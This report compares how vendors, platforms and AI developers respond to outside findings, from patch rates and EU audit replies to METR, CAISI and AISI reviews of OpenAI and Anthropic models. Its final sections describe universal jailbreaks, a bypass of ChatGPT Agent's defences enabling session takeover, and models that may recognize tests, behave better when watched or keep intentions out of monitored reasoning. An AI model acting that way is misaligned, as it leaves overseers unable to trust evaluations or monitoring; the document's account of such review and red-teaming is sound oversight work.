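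Willis argues that for users, a flaw isn't fixed until they have installed the update. Project Zero's list has a column for the date when a fix first protected a user's device, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 flaws fixed in 2026.

### The list of exploited flaws

Most organizations have far more software updates than they can install at once. In November 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began publishing the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of the flaws that matter most. Each listed flaw must have an entry in the public register of known flaws, an available remedy, and evidence that attackers have tried to use it. CISA based the directive behind the list, *BOD 22-01*, on a finding that attackers had used less than 4 percent of all known flaws.

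The directive required civilian federal agencies to deal with each listed flaw by a set date, typically three weeks after CISA listed it. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

The security-ratings company Bitsight measured repair times by scanning the internet-facing systems of more than a million organizations in 2023. It could detect about a fifth of the flaws listed in the CISA KEV catalog. Organizations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one (Edwards, 2024, *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*).

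Much of that gap comes from severity, since nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30 percent of the others. Listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws, but organizations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones. Publicity may explain some of the remaining difference, because a flaw that attackers are using tends to make the news whether or not CISA lists it.

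The deadlines bind only federal agencies, so comparing agencies with other organizations is a better test of the deadlines' effect. Overall, organizations fixed only 40 percent of listed flaws on time. Federal agencies were 63 percent more likely than others to meet the deadline, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 54 percent on time and other organizations fixed 34 percent.

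Federal agencies' faster repairs don't seem to reflect a general habit of public offices, because Edwards found that government as a whole, including state and local bodies, was one of the slowest sectors. CISA's own figures, reported by SecurityWeek, also show a larger improvement where the deadlines apply. The number of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent at federal agencies and by 31 percent at local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A deadline for each item and a duty to report on it therefore seem to have sped up repairs, even without a penalty, though federal agencies might have been faster without the directive too.

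Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which covers more than 13,000 organizations, found that they had fully fixed 26 percent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, gives a more favorable account of the work of the people doing the repairs. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports a median of nine days from detection to repair, the same as before. Verizon's median probably differs because Qualys counts each copy of a flaw separately, while Verizon waits until an organization has fixed all its copies. In 2025, Qualys recorded 527 million copies of flaws on CISA's list, almost eight times as many as four years earlier. Organizations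 repaired more of them than ever, but 35 percent were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent in 2024.

Abbasi also shows that the share of flaws fixed early can fall even when organizations make more early repairs. In 2025 organizations fixed 63.7 million copies before CISA had listed the flaw, 30 percent more than in 2024. Because the total grew faster, the share fixed early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent. Qualys sells automated repair tools, so it has an interest in concluding that organizations need automated repair, but its figures do support the view that the workload grew faster than the capacity to handle it.

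### Penetration tests

A penetration test is a paid attempt to break into a client's systems. The client gets a private report on the weaknesses, and the tester normally can't publish it or make the client act on it.

The latest figures come from Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026*, which analyses more than 16,500 tests that the company Cobalt carried out for nearly 3,000 organizations. Clients had resolved 52 percent of all findings. The typical organization had resolved 86 percent of its high-risk findings, which suggests that clients concentrate on the most serious problems. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because a few organizations with many unfixed problems can lower the overall rate without affecting the typical organization's rate.

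Clients had resolved 38 percent of the high-risk findings from tests of AI and large language model applications, the lowest rate for any type of test. In those tests, 32 percent of findings were rated high-risk, compared with 12 percent across all tests. One plausible reason for the low repair rate is that many companies build their applications on a model they bought from someone else and can't repair themselves.

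The 38 percent is still an improvement on 21 percent a year earlier. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes the 21 percent as the share of all flaws in generative AI apps that clients had resolved, whereas the 2026 report treats it as the rate for high-risk flaws only.

Cobalt sells these tests and publishes the results as marketing. It compares "elite" teams that resolve problems in 10 days with others that take 249, and a wide gap helps it sell tests. Its clients also chose to pay for a test, so they may care more about security than the average company. No public body collects comparable figures.

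In a survey included in the report, 57 percent of top executives said their organization consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15 percent of the people doing the security work agreed. An AI developer's leadership could be just as wrong about its own repairs if nobody checks them.

### When finding flaws became cheap

Until recently, finding a serious flaw took a skilled person days or weeks, which limited the number of reports. Project Zero sent vendors about 180 reports a year. AI removed that limit in 2026. By mid-November the public register had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI (Clubic, November 2026, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*).

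The best-documented case is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Open-source software is free for anyone to use and modify, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic publishes running totals and a ledger of its reports. Each ledger entry includes a digital fingerprint that keeps the flaw secret but lets anyone check later that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. But Openwall (2026) noted in May that the ledger didn't name a project until the project had fixed the flaw, so outsiders couldn't see who was late, as they can with Project Zero's list.

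The table follows the findings from discovery to repair. The first five figures are from Anthropic's dashboard, and the last is from VulnCheck's review of the ledger (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
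| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic, possibly with false alarms | 3,225 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck counted another 4,866 findings that maintainers had received but that weren't marked fixed, which puts the repair rate at about 4 percent. Anthropic's count in May put the rate at 6 percent, with 97 of 1,596 reported flaws patched. Fixes more than doubled between the two counts, but reports more than tripled.

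Maintainers haven't necessarily ignored the other 96 percent, because the ledger includes recent reports and a maintainer may fix a flaw without telling Anthropic. The reports also vary in quality. VulnCheck cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads work on the data-transfer tool curl. Of the five findings he received from Mythos, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability.

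VulnCheck doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 90 percent of the reviewed findings are real. It noted that, five months into the project, the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. The claim and the count could both be right, because a duplicate can describe a real flaw, but maintainers still have to read the duplicates. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and competes for attention in this field, but Anthropic's corrections partly support its criticism. On November 2, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reports duplicated others, according to its *About this dashboard*.

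Most of the backlog hasn't reached the maintainers. Outside firms had reviewed only one in six of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says human review limits its pace. Sending everything unreviewed would move the work to volunteers, who already have too much of it. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, curl and the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people for finding flaws in open-source software, closed their reporting programmes because of a flood of AI-generated reports.

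Large companies have coped better. In May Anthropic reported that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. But every extra patch adds work for the organizations that must install it, and they were already falling behind in 2025.

A fixed disclosure deadline is harder to justify when people using AI send a volunteer-run project more reports than it can handle. The 90-day rule works when a vendor has the staff to fix a flaw and lacks only the motivation. A volunteer with 50 new reports may have neither the time nor the money, and publishing the flaws on day 90 would expose users without speeding up the repairs. People who find flaws with AI could limit their reports to what a project can handle, or send a tested fix with each one.

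### Deciding what to fix first

Attackers use only a small share of known flaws. VulnCheck estimates that this share has stayed near 1.4 percent during the surge, which would be about 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026. An organization that fixes the flaws attackers use first can remove most of its immediate danger with a small part of the work.

A raw count of open findings can mislead. A company with 500 open flaws on machines that outsiders can't reach may be safer than one with five on its public website, if attackers are already using those five. The count also depends on whether it includes every copy of a flaw or counts each flaw once. Qualys recorded 527 million copies from a list of about 1,500 flaws. The count can also drop without any repairs, as Anthropic's did in November. A more useful figure is the number of high-risk findings past their deadlines.

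CISA adopted this approach in a new directive in June 2026, partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack (CISA (2026)). The deadline now depends on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is on the exploited list, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack would give partial or total control. Satter (2026) reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that agencies have three days to fix, disable or disconnect the systems with the worst flaws. In some cases they must also check whether an attacker got in before the repair. The least urgent flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

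FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies companies to sell cloud services to the government, made matching rules compulsory from December 7, 2026. A provider that isn't ready by then can keep its certificate under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will announce to all agencies. A provider that still isn't ready after March 7, 2027 will lose its certificate.

Sorting flaws this way is risky because attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. A flaw also joins the exploited list only after someone notices an attack, which may be too late for the first victims. CISA found that attackers had used 42 percent of the exploited flaws on the day they became public.

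Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* reports that when the directive came out, CISA had rated only 45.8 percent of recorded flaws on the questions about automation and control. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells ratings for most of the rest. An agency that doesn't buy them has to assess the flaws CISA hasn't rated before it knows how long it has to fix them.

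## Online platforms that must answer their auditors in public

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the results. A platform can reject the auditor's recommendations, but it has to publish its reasons. This is called a *comply or explain* rule.

The duty covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces the Act against them. The list includes Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and AliExpress. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026 and classed it as a search engine.

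### From audit to reply

For each legal obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. For either of the last two, the auditor should also recommend specific measures. Article 37(6), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, then gives the platform one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" setting out what it will do. If the platform rejects a recommendation, it must justify this and describe any alternative measures it has taken. Under Article 42, it must publish the audit and its implementation report within three months of receiving the audit, though it can redact sensitive information.

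The PCAOB, by contrast, keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control private while the firm works on them. A platform can't keep a finding out of the public audit by fixing it quickly, but it can use its reply to show that it has acted.

Platforms published the first round of audits at the end of 2024 and the second a year later. The third is still coming out. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two:

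| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |

The share of negative conclusions almost halved, but this may overstate the improvement. The three kinds of conclusion add up to 100 percent, so the calculation leaves out every obligation on which an auditor declined to give a conclusion. Four of the services were also new in 2025. KPMG also has an interest in the subject because it audits some of the platforms.

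The overall opinions are even less informative, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative.

### X and its two auditors

FTI Consulting audited X (formerly Twitter) in 2024. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, it was the only auditor in the first round to give a negative conclusion on how a platform handled "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content.

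X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) contains 37 items responding to its auditor, FTI. X refused to make the recommended change in 12 of them, and in 11 of those 12 it entered "Not applicable" in the field for alternative measures.

At least seven of the 37 items concerned negative conclusions. X agreed to act on three of these, all about the contents of its transparency reports. It refused to act on another three, about protecting minors, assessing systemic risks and reducing those risks. The seventh concerned posts that are illegal in several countries. FTI had suggested that the Commission and the platforms work out a solution together, and X offered to take part.

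X refused three other recommendations partly because FTI had rated it "positive with comments" on the related obligations. X treated that rating as a pass, although it is meant to come with improvements.

In five of the 12 refusals, X cited the Commission's ongoing investigation of the same obligations. On risk assessment, for example, it wrote that it "does not intend to implement the auditor's recommendations" because they might conflict with the Commission's decision. The concern is reasonable because the Commission's interpretation of the Act carries more weight than an auditor's. But some of FTI's requests were basic. It wanted X to assess the risks of each of its recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts people see. The Act explicitly requires platforms to consider these systems. X had also told FTI that it had assessed the risks of how it uses data, but never produced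 the assessment. Waiting for the Commission could also take years, since the investigation began in December 2023 and two years later the Commission had still not ruled on X's handling of systemic risks.

For the 2025 audit, X replaced FTI with BDO's British firm. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to often withhold a conclusion on anything the Commission is investigating.

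BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 obligations. BDO gave no conclusion on ten of them because of the Commission's investigations. For another 14, it checked only the design of X's procedures, because X had reported no cases that required their use. It rated the other 51 positive or positive with comments. The overall opinion was negative only because of the ten missing conclusions.

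Five of the 12 recommendations that X had refused concerned obligations on which BDO gave no conclusion. BDO made no recommendations on the other seven, and X (2025) didn't mention them in its reply. One of the seven was FTI's call for stronger age checks. X had said it would wait for the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, which came out in July 2025, just after the period BDO audited. X may have improved its protections in the meantime, but it didn't describe any change in its reply.

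The 2025 audit repeated none of FTI's findings. But counting repeat findings is useful only if both auditors examine the same obligations and apply similar standards.

### Google's 21 negative conclusions

Google kept the same auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), for its five services. Its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) counts 352 audited obligations, with 21 negative conclusions and 26 that were positive with comments.

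Google reported that it had fixed 18 of the 21 problems behind the negative conclusions (86 percent). EY had confirmed 11 of those fixes during the audit (52 percent of the 21 problems), and Google made the other seven after the audit period ended.

Nine of the 21 negative conclusions related to the first year's audit. The timing of the audits explains much of this overlap. The second audit covered the year from June 1, 2024, which began before the first reports came out. For several obligations, EY also required Google's controls to have worked for at least 95 percent of the year, so Google would have had to fix those problems within about 18 days of June 1 to avoid a second negative conclusion. EY confirmed that Google had fixed all nine by the end of the second audit.

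EY made recommendations on the 31 findings that Google hadn't fixed during the audit. Google wrote that it had carried out many of the recommendations and started on the rest, but some of its commitments are vague. For example, EY found that 23 of YouTube's 33 sets of terms were missing in two of the EU's 24 official languages, and recommended publishing the terms in those languages. Google replied that YouTube would "assess those policies" and then act "to the extent necessary and appropriate", possibly by updating its own benchmarks, which could resolve the finding without any translation.

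Google reasonably objects that one negative conclusion shouldn't decide the overall opinion on a service. Google Shopping, for instance, received a negative conclusion because one policy on product ratings lacked a summary. A severity rating for each finding would help readers tell a missing summary from a failure to protect children.

### Who sets the standard

The Act uses vague words such as "timely" and "frequently", and auditors have mostly let platforms define them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) gives EY's audit of Facebook as an example. EY usually tested compliance with each obligation against the text of the Act plus any definition that Facebook's owner, Meta, had supplied. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. Facebook had decided that a "timely" decision on a user's complaint could take 72 hours, and that seven violations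 in a year counted as posting illegal content "frequently".

The audits at least made these definitions public, so outsiders can challenge them. But an auditor who doesn't interpret the law can miss a violation. The Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version didn't stay switched on, and EY didn't raise the problem.

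Holznagel also found little sign of ambitious testing. Auditors could have sent a platform many reports of illegal content and measured how it responded, but they seem not to have tried. The big accounting firms stated that they gave no opinion on the design or operation of platforms' algorithms.

The most serious gaps concern obligations that the Commission is investigating. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including those on systemic risk and the protection of minors. Auditors argue that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that allows such gaps, and FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor can reach conclusions during an investigation. The practice removes independent scrutiny from the obligations where the Commission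 already suspects a problem.

Auditors also depend on the platforms for their fees. European Commission rules define the auditor as an organization that the platform "has contracted". FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) declares that the firm's fee didn't depend on the result and that its team hadn't worked on other projects for X in the previous year. These safeguards don't stop a platform from replacing a critical auditor. Albert argues that X replaced FTI with BDO because it could expect BDO to withhold conclusions. The switch doesn't prove a bad motive, since X was free to change auditors and some other EU audit rules require companies to do so periodically. But it does show other auditors that they can lose a client over a critical report.

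Redactions also hide some details. X's 2024 reply, for example, redacts which team would check for people who misuse its system for reporting illegal content. A bigger problem is that auditors describe their methods and evidence so vaguely that researchers struggle to judge the conclusions.

It is therefore unclear how much the platforms improved between the two rounds. The campaign group Liberties compared the platforms' risk assessments from 2024 and 2025 and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they describe and address threats to elections and public debate.

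### What the Commission does with the audits

In 2023 the European Commission predicted that publishing the audits would bring a "step-change" in transparency and give regulators valuable information. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national authorities used the first round to look for the most common risks.

There is no public sign that the Commission has based an enforcement decision on an audit finding. By January 2026, it had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations. KPMG attributes the investigations to the platforms' answers to those requests. Only one investigation had led to a fine, of €120 million against X in December 2025. Echo Live's *Irish arm of Elon Musk's X records loss of €240.5m* reported that the fine concerned X's blue checkmarks, its public database of advertisements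 and researchers' access to data, and that X planned to challenge it in court. The Commission had opened its investigation of X three months before FTI began auditing the company.

The audit could have led X to fix its advertising database earlier. In August 2024, FTI recommended better search functions, such as letting people search several countries at once, but X refused because of the investigation. Even FTI, the harshest auditor, was more lenient than the Commission, since it rated this obligation "positive with comments" and the Commission later found a violation.

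After the fine, X promised to improve the database's search features and response times. The European Commission gave X six months from July 16, 2026, to do so (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). If X meets that deadline, users will get a better search about 29 months after FTI asked for one.

The action plan also requires another independent audit, and X must fully implement any recommendations, whereas before it could refuse if it explained why. A board of national regulators still considered the audit arrangements insufficient, so the Commission clarified several points that X must take into account.

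Platforms that haven't reached this stage can keep refusing. Pornhub has again declined to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive users to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, which audits Pornhub too, rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). The Act doesn't automatically penalize a platform for repeated negative audit conclusions. The Commission has to decide whether to investigate, and then prove its own case.

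### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta follows a voluntary version of comply or explain with its Oversight Board, a body it funds to review its decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding. Meta has also committed to publicly answering each of the Board's broader, non-binding recommendations within 60 days, according to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*.

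Meta and the Oversight Board separately track how Meta responds to the Board's recommendations. By the end of 2025, Meta had answered 326 recommendations and had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 percent of them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. This is closer to an acceptance rate than an implementation rate, and it includes recommendations that Meta has only agreed to study. By the Board's count, Meta has implemented 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations, according to the blog post *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025).

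The Board's figure probably includes some partial fixes, or things that Meta says it was already doing. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta listed 49 recommendations as in progress and 17 as long-term projects, so 66 of the 326, or 20 percent, were unfinished. If Meta had fully implemented another 75 percent, only about 15 would be left for it to have refused. But by its own count, Meta had not committed to implementing or even exploring about 65. Neither headline figure shows how many recommendations Meta carried out in part or declined.

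The Oversight Board's item-by-item assessments are more useful, because they distinguish fixes Meta has reported from fixes it has demonstrated. For example, the Board had asked Meta to keep auditing a representative sample of its automated removals so that it could reverse mistakes and learn from them. Meta replied that it had done this or was already doing it, and the Board recorded that Meta hadn't published information to show it. The Board can't inspect Meta's systems to check, but readers can see that the fix is unproven.

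The Board also keeps judging its recommendations after Meta's first reply. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a change of auditor and the passage of a year were enough for X's 12 refusals to disappear from its published replies.

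## Outside reviews and red-teaming of AI models before release

The most complete public record of how an AI developer responded to outside reviewers is for gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released on August 5, 2025. The model is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download it and train it further. OpenAI can't recall downloaded copies or add safeguards to them later, so it had to deal with any serious problem before the release.

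### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

Someone could retrain an open-weight model to help with biological or computer attacks. To see how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become, OpenAI retrained copies of it for those purposes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the copies didn't reach "High" capability, a risk level in the company's safety policy, when tested.

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent. After the release, it published its own count of what OpenAI had done:

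| Type of recommendation | Urgent ones carried out | All carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | – | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 (83%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, so that a test doesn't underestimate its abilities. For example, METR wanted OpenAI to retrain the model on material closer to ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data.

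According to METR, the model card lists OpenAI as having completed nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's own count differs, probably because of one urgent recommendation, which asked OpenAI to set out clear criteria for rating a model "High" and to justify them. The card lists this recommendation as done, but METR counts it as only partly addressed.

The criteria mattered because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. A model's rating could therefore depend on a single test. OpenAI explained why it kept ProtocolQA, but said that it reaches its decisions through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. The card compares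 the model's scores with those of human experts, but outsiders still can't tell which combination of results would have led OpenAI to rate the model "High".

METR was lenient on another urgent recommendation. It had asked for charts showing how the model's performance in biology and cybersecurity improves with more computing time, and it counted this as implemented even though it found such charts for only one test. If METR had treated that as a partial fix too, its total would have been seven of 17.

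OpenAI gave priority to the urgent recommendations and, by METR's count, carried out only three of the other 11. The card's own totals, which cover all three reviewers, show the same pattern. OpenAI reports acting on nine of the 12 recommendations that reviewers called urgent and two of the ten others, or 11 of 22 overall.

Almost all of these fixes improved the tests or how OpenAI reported them. They made OpenAI's conclusion about the model more reliable but didn't make the model safer. These fixes could have prevented harm only if a better test had produced a worrying result and OpenAI had then delayed or changed the release.

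### Refusals and limits

The card's appendix gives OpenAI's reasons for turning down three urgent recommendations:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model make several attempts and keep the best | It had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating all the tests |
| Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for "High", because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly | ProtocolQA provided a unique safety signal, and broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release |
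| Measure how much an open model could add by answering what closed models refuse | Closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions used in testing, so the comparison would reveal little |

None of these is on METR's list of urgent items, so they must have come from the other two reviewers. OpenAI's reasons are more informative than most of X's replies to its auditor, because another expert could check, for example, whether repeated attempts would have made little difference. But the card gives no reasons for the other eight recommendations that OpenAI didn't adopt. METR says that OpenAI gave it reasons for refusing, but the public can't assess them.

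OpenAI also limited the reviewers' recommendations to those that concerned elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. (METR made its one recommendation on safeguards under an earlier version of these rules.) The review didn't cover whether OpenAI should release the model.

A time limit is reasonable for a review just before a release, since a six-month experiment would come too late. But it also makes the implementation rate look better by excluding the most difficult work. OpenAI carried out about half of a list it had already limited to work it could do in three weeks. It could also have accepted longer projects and applied them to its next model.

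METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's text. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage, part of METR's discussion of the criteria for "High", compared the published research paper with an earlier draft. Readers therefore can't see how OpenAI changed its paper in response to the recommendation the two organizations disagree about.

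### Flaws reported by government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are government bodies that test AI products under voluntary agreements with developers. The table shows what they reported to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

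| What the institutes tested | Flaws reported | Time to repair | Retested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent's security (CAISI) | 2 | One business day | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse (AISI) | More than 12 reports | Not given, but work ran from May to August | Yes, repeatedly |
| Anthropic's filters for harmful content (both institutes) | Not given | Not given | The institutes tested several versions |

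ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on the user's behalf. The two flaws could have let an attacker take over that computer for the session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other defences would block an attack. It then found a way past those defences that worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first assessment, OpenAI would have had good reason to treat both flaws as minor.

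One business day is fast, given that Project Zero gives vendors seven days even when attackers are already using a flaw. It probably helped that ChatGPT Agent is an online service, so OpenAI could repair it without waiting for customers to install an update. But OpenAI doesn't mention whether CAISI tried the attack again after the repair.

OpenAI had already red-teamed ChatGPT Agent extensively before launching it in July 2025. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts to break it, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers used the findings to write fixes before launch. The researchers specialized in biological safety, so they may not have looked for the kind of flaw that CAISI found.

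### Blocking one attack or a whole class

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer has forbidden. A *universal* jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. A developer can often quickly block the specific input that a red team reports, but it is harder to change the system so that every attack of the same kind fails.

AISI's work with OpenAI was designed to deal with this. The institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. Some of the reports led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies. OpenAI also retrained some of its *classifiers*, the models that flag harmful content, and used the universal jailbreaks AISI had found to measure whether its monitoring was improving.

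By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

AISI also had advantages that a real attacker wouldn't have. OpenAI let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and turned off the system that bans accounts. An outsider would therefore have found the safeguards harder to break than AISI did. Bans offer less protection, though, if an attacker can keep opening new accounts.

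An AI system that blocks most attacks can still fail against someone who keeps trying. VentureBeat reports that ChatGPT Agent scored 95 percent in a test of its resistance to one category of attack. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers can improve their odds by learning from their failures.

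According to Burges Salmon's summary, the institutes' findings led Anthropic to make targeted improvements to its filters and also to change their architecture. A targeted improvement is more likely to stop a specific attack, while a new architecture has a better chance of stopping a whole class of attacks. The summary doesn't give results for either change.

Most of the public detail about these repairs comes from the companies that made them. AISI refers readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic on how the institutes helped find and fix flaws.

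### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR mostly examines their argument and evidence. It reads an unredacted draft, asks questions, and classifies its objections as minor, significant or critical. Anthropic then revises the report and METR reviews it again.

Two of the reports concern *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. The figures come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and from a count of the issues listed in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), excluding those METR later removed.

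| Models covered | Issues before revision | Issues after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |

METR found no critical issues in either report and agreed both times that the risk was low. The larger drop in 2025 may be partly because there was more time, as Anthropic and METR exchanged drafts for about two months that year. In 2026 Anthropic sent back a revised report six days after receiving METR's draft review, though the two had already been corresponding for two weeks.

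In 2025, one of METR's questions led Anthropic to discover a mistake. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check for bad intentions, but this works less well if training has taught the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

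METR dropped other issues after private explanations that the public can't check. For example, METR wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had. Anthropic gave METR some information, and METR removed the issue.

The 2026 revision improved the report's argument, but Anthropic had not yet done the work METR recommended. METR made nine recommendations in its February review, and all nine appear again in the March version (METR, 2026). Most asked for new experiments or analysis, which Anthropic could hardly have finished in three weeks. Another was to monitor close to 100 percent of usage of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead of 10 percent.

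In both 2025 and 2026, a significant issue was that Anthropic's tests might be misleading because the model could recognize them as tests and behave better than usual. Anthropic's first report, in 2025, stated that its conclusions depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company might supervise it less carefully. The 2026 report dropped this safeguard. METR asked Anthropic in February to restore it and was still asking in March.

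Later reports took up several of METR's concerns. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described red-teaming of the monitoring the company uses during training, which was close to something METR had recommended. Three days later, Anthropic corrected the document to clarify that it had tested one key component, not the full system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on evaluating the company's monitoring of how staff use its models. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

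It is hard to say how much of this was due to METR, since Anthropic may have planned some of the work anyway. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report also doesn't record what happened to each recommendation METR made in 2025. A table like the one for gpt-oss would have made this much clearer.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

METR has been more critical of Anthropic's claims about how far AI can automate research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low. METR agreed with the claim, but only because of other evidence. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

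METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) finds no remaining issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it was based on changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR promised a further review if the published changes affected its opinion. The NTSB would still classify a recommendation at this stage as open, with an "acceptable response".

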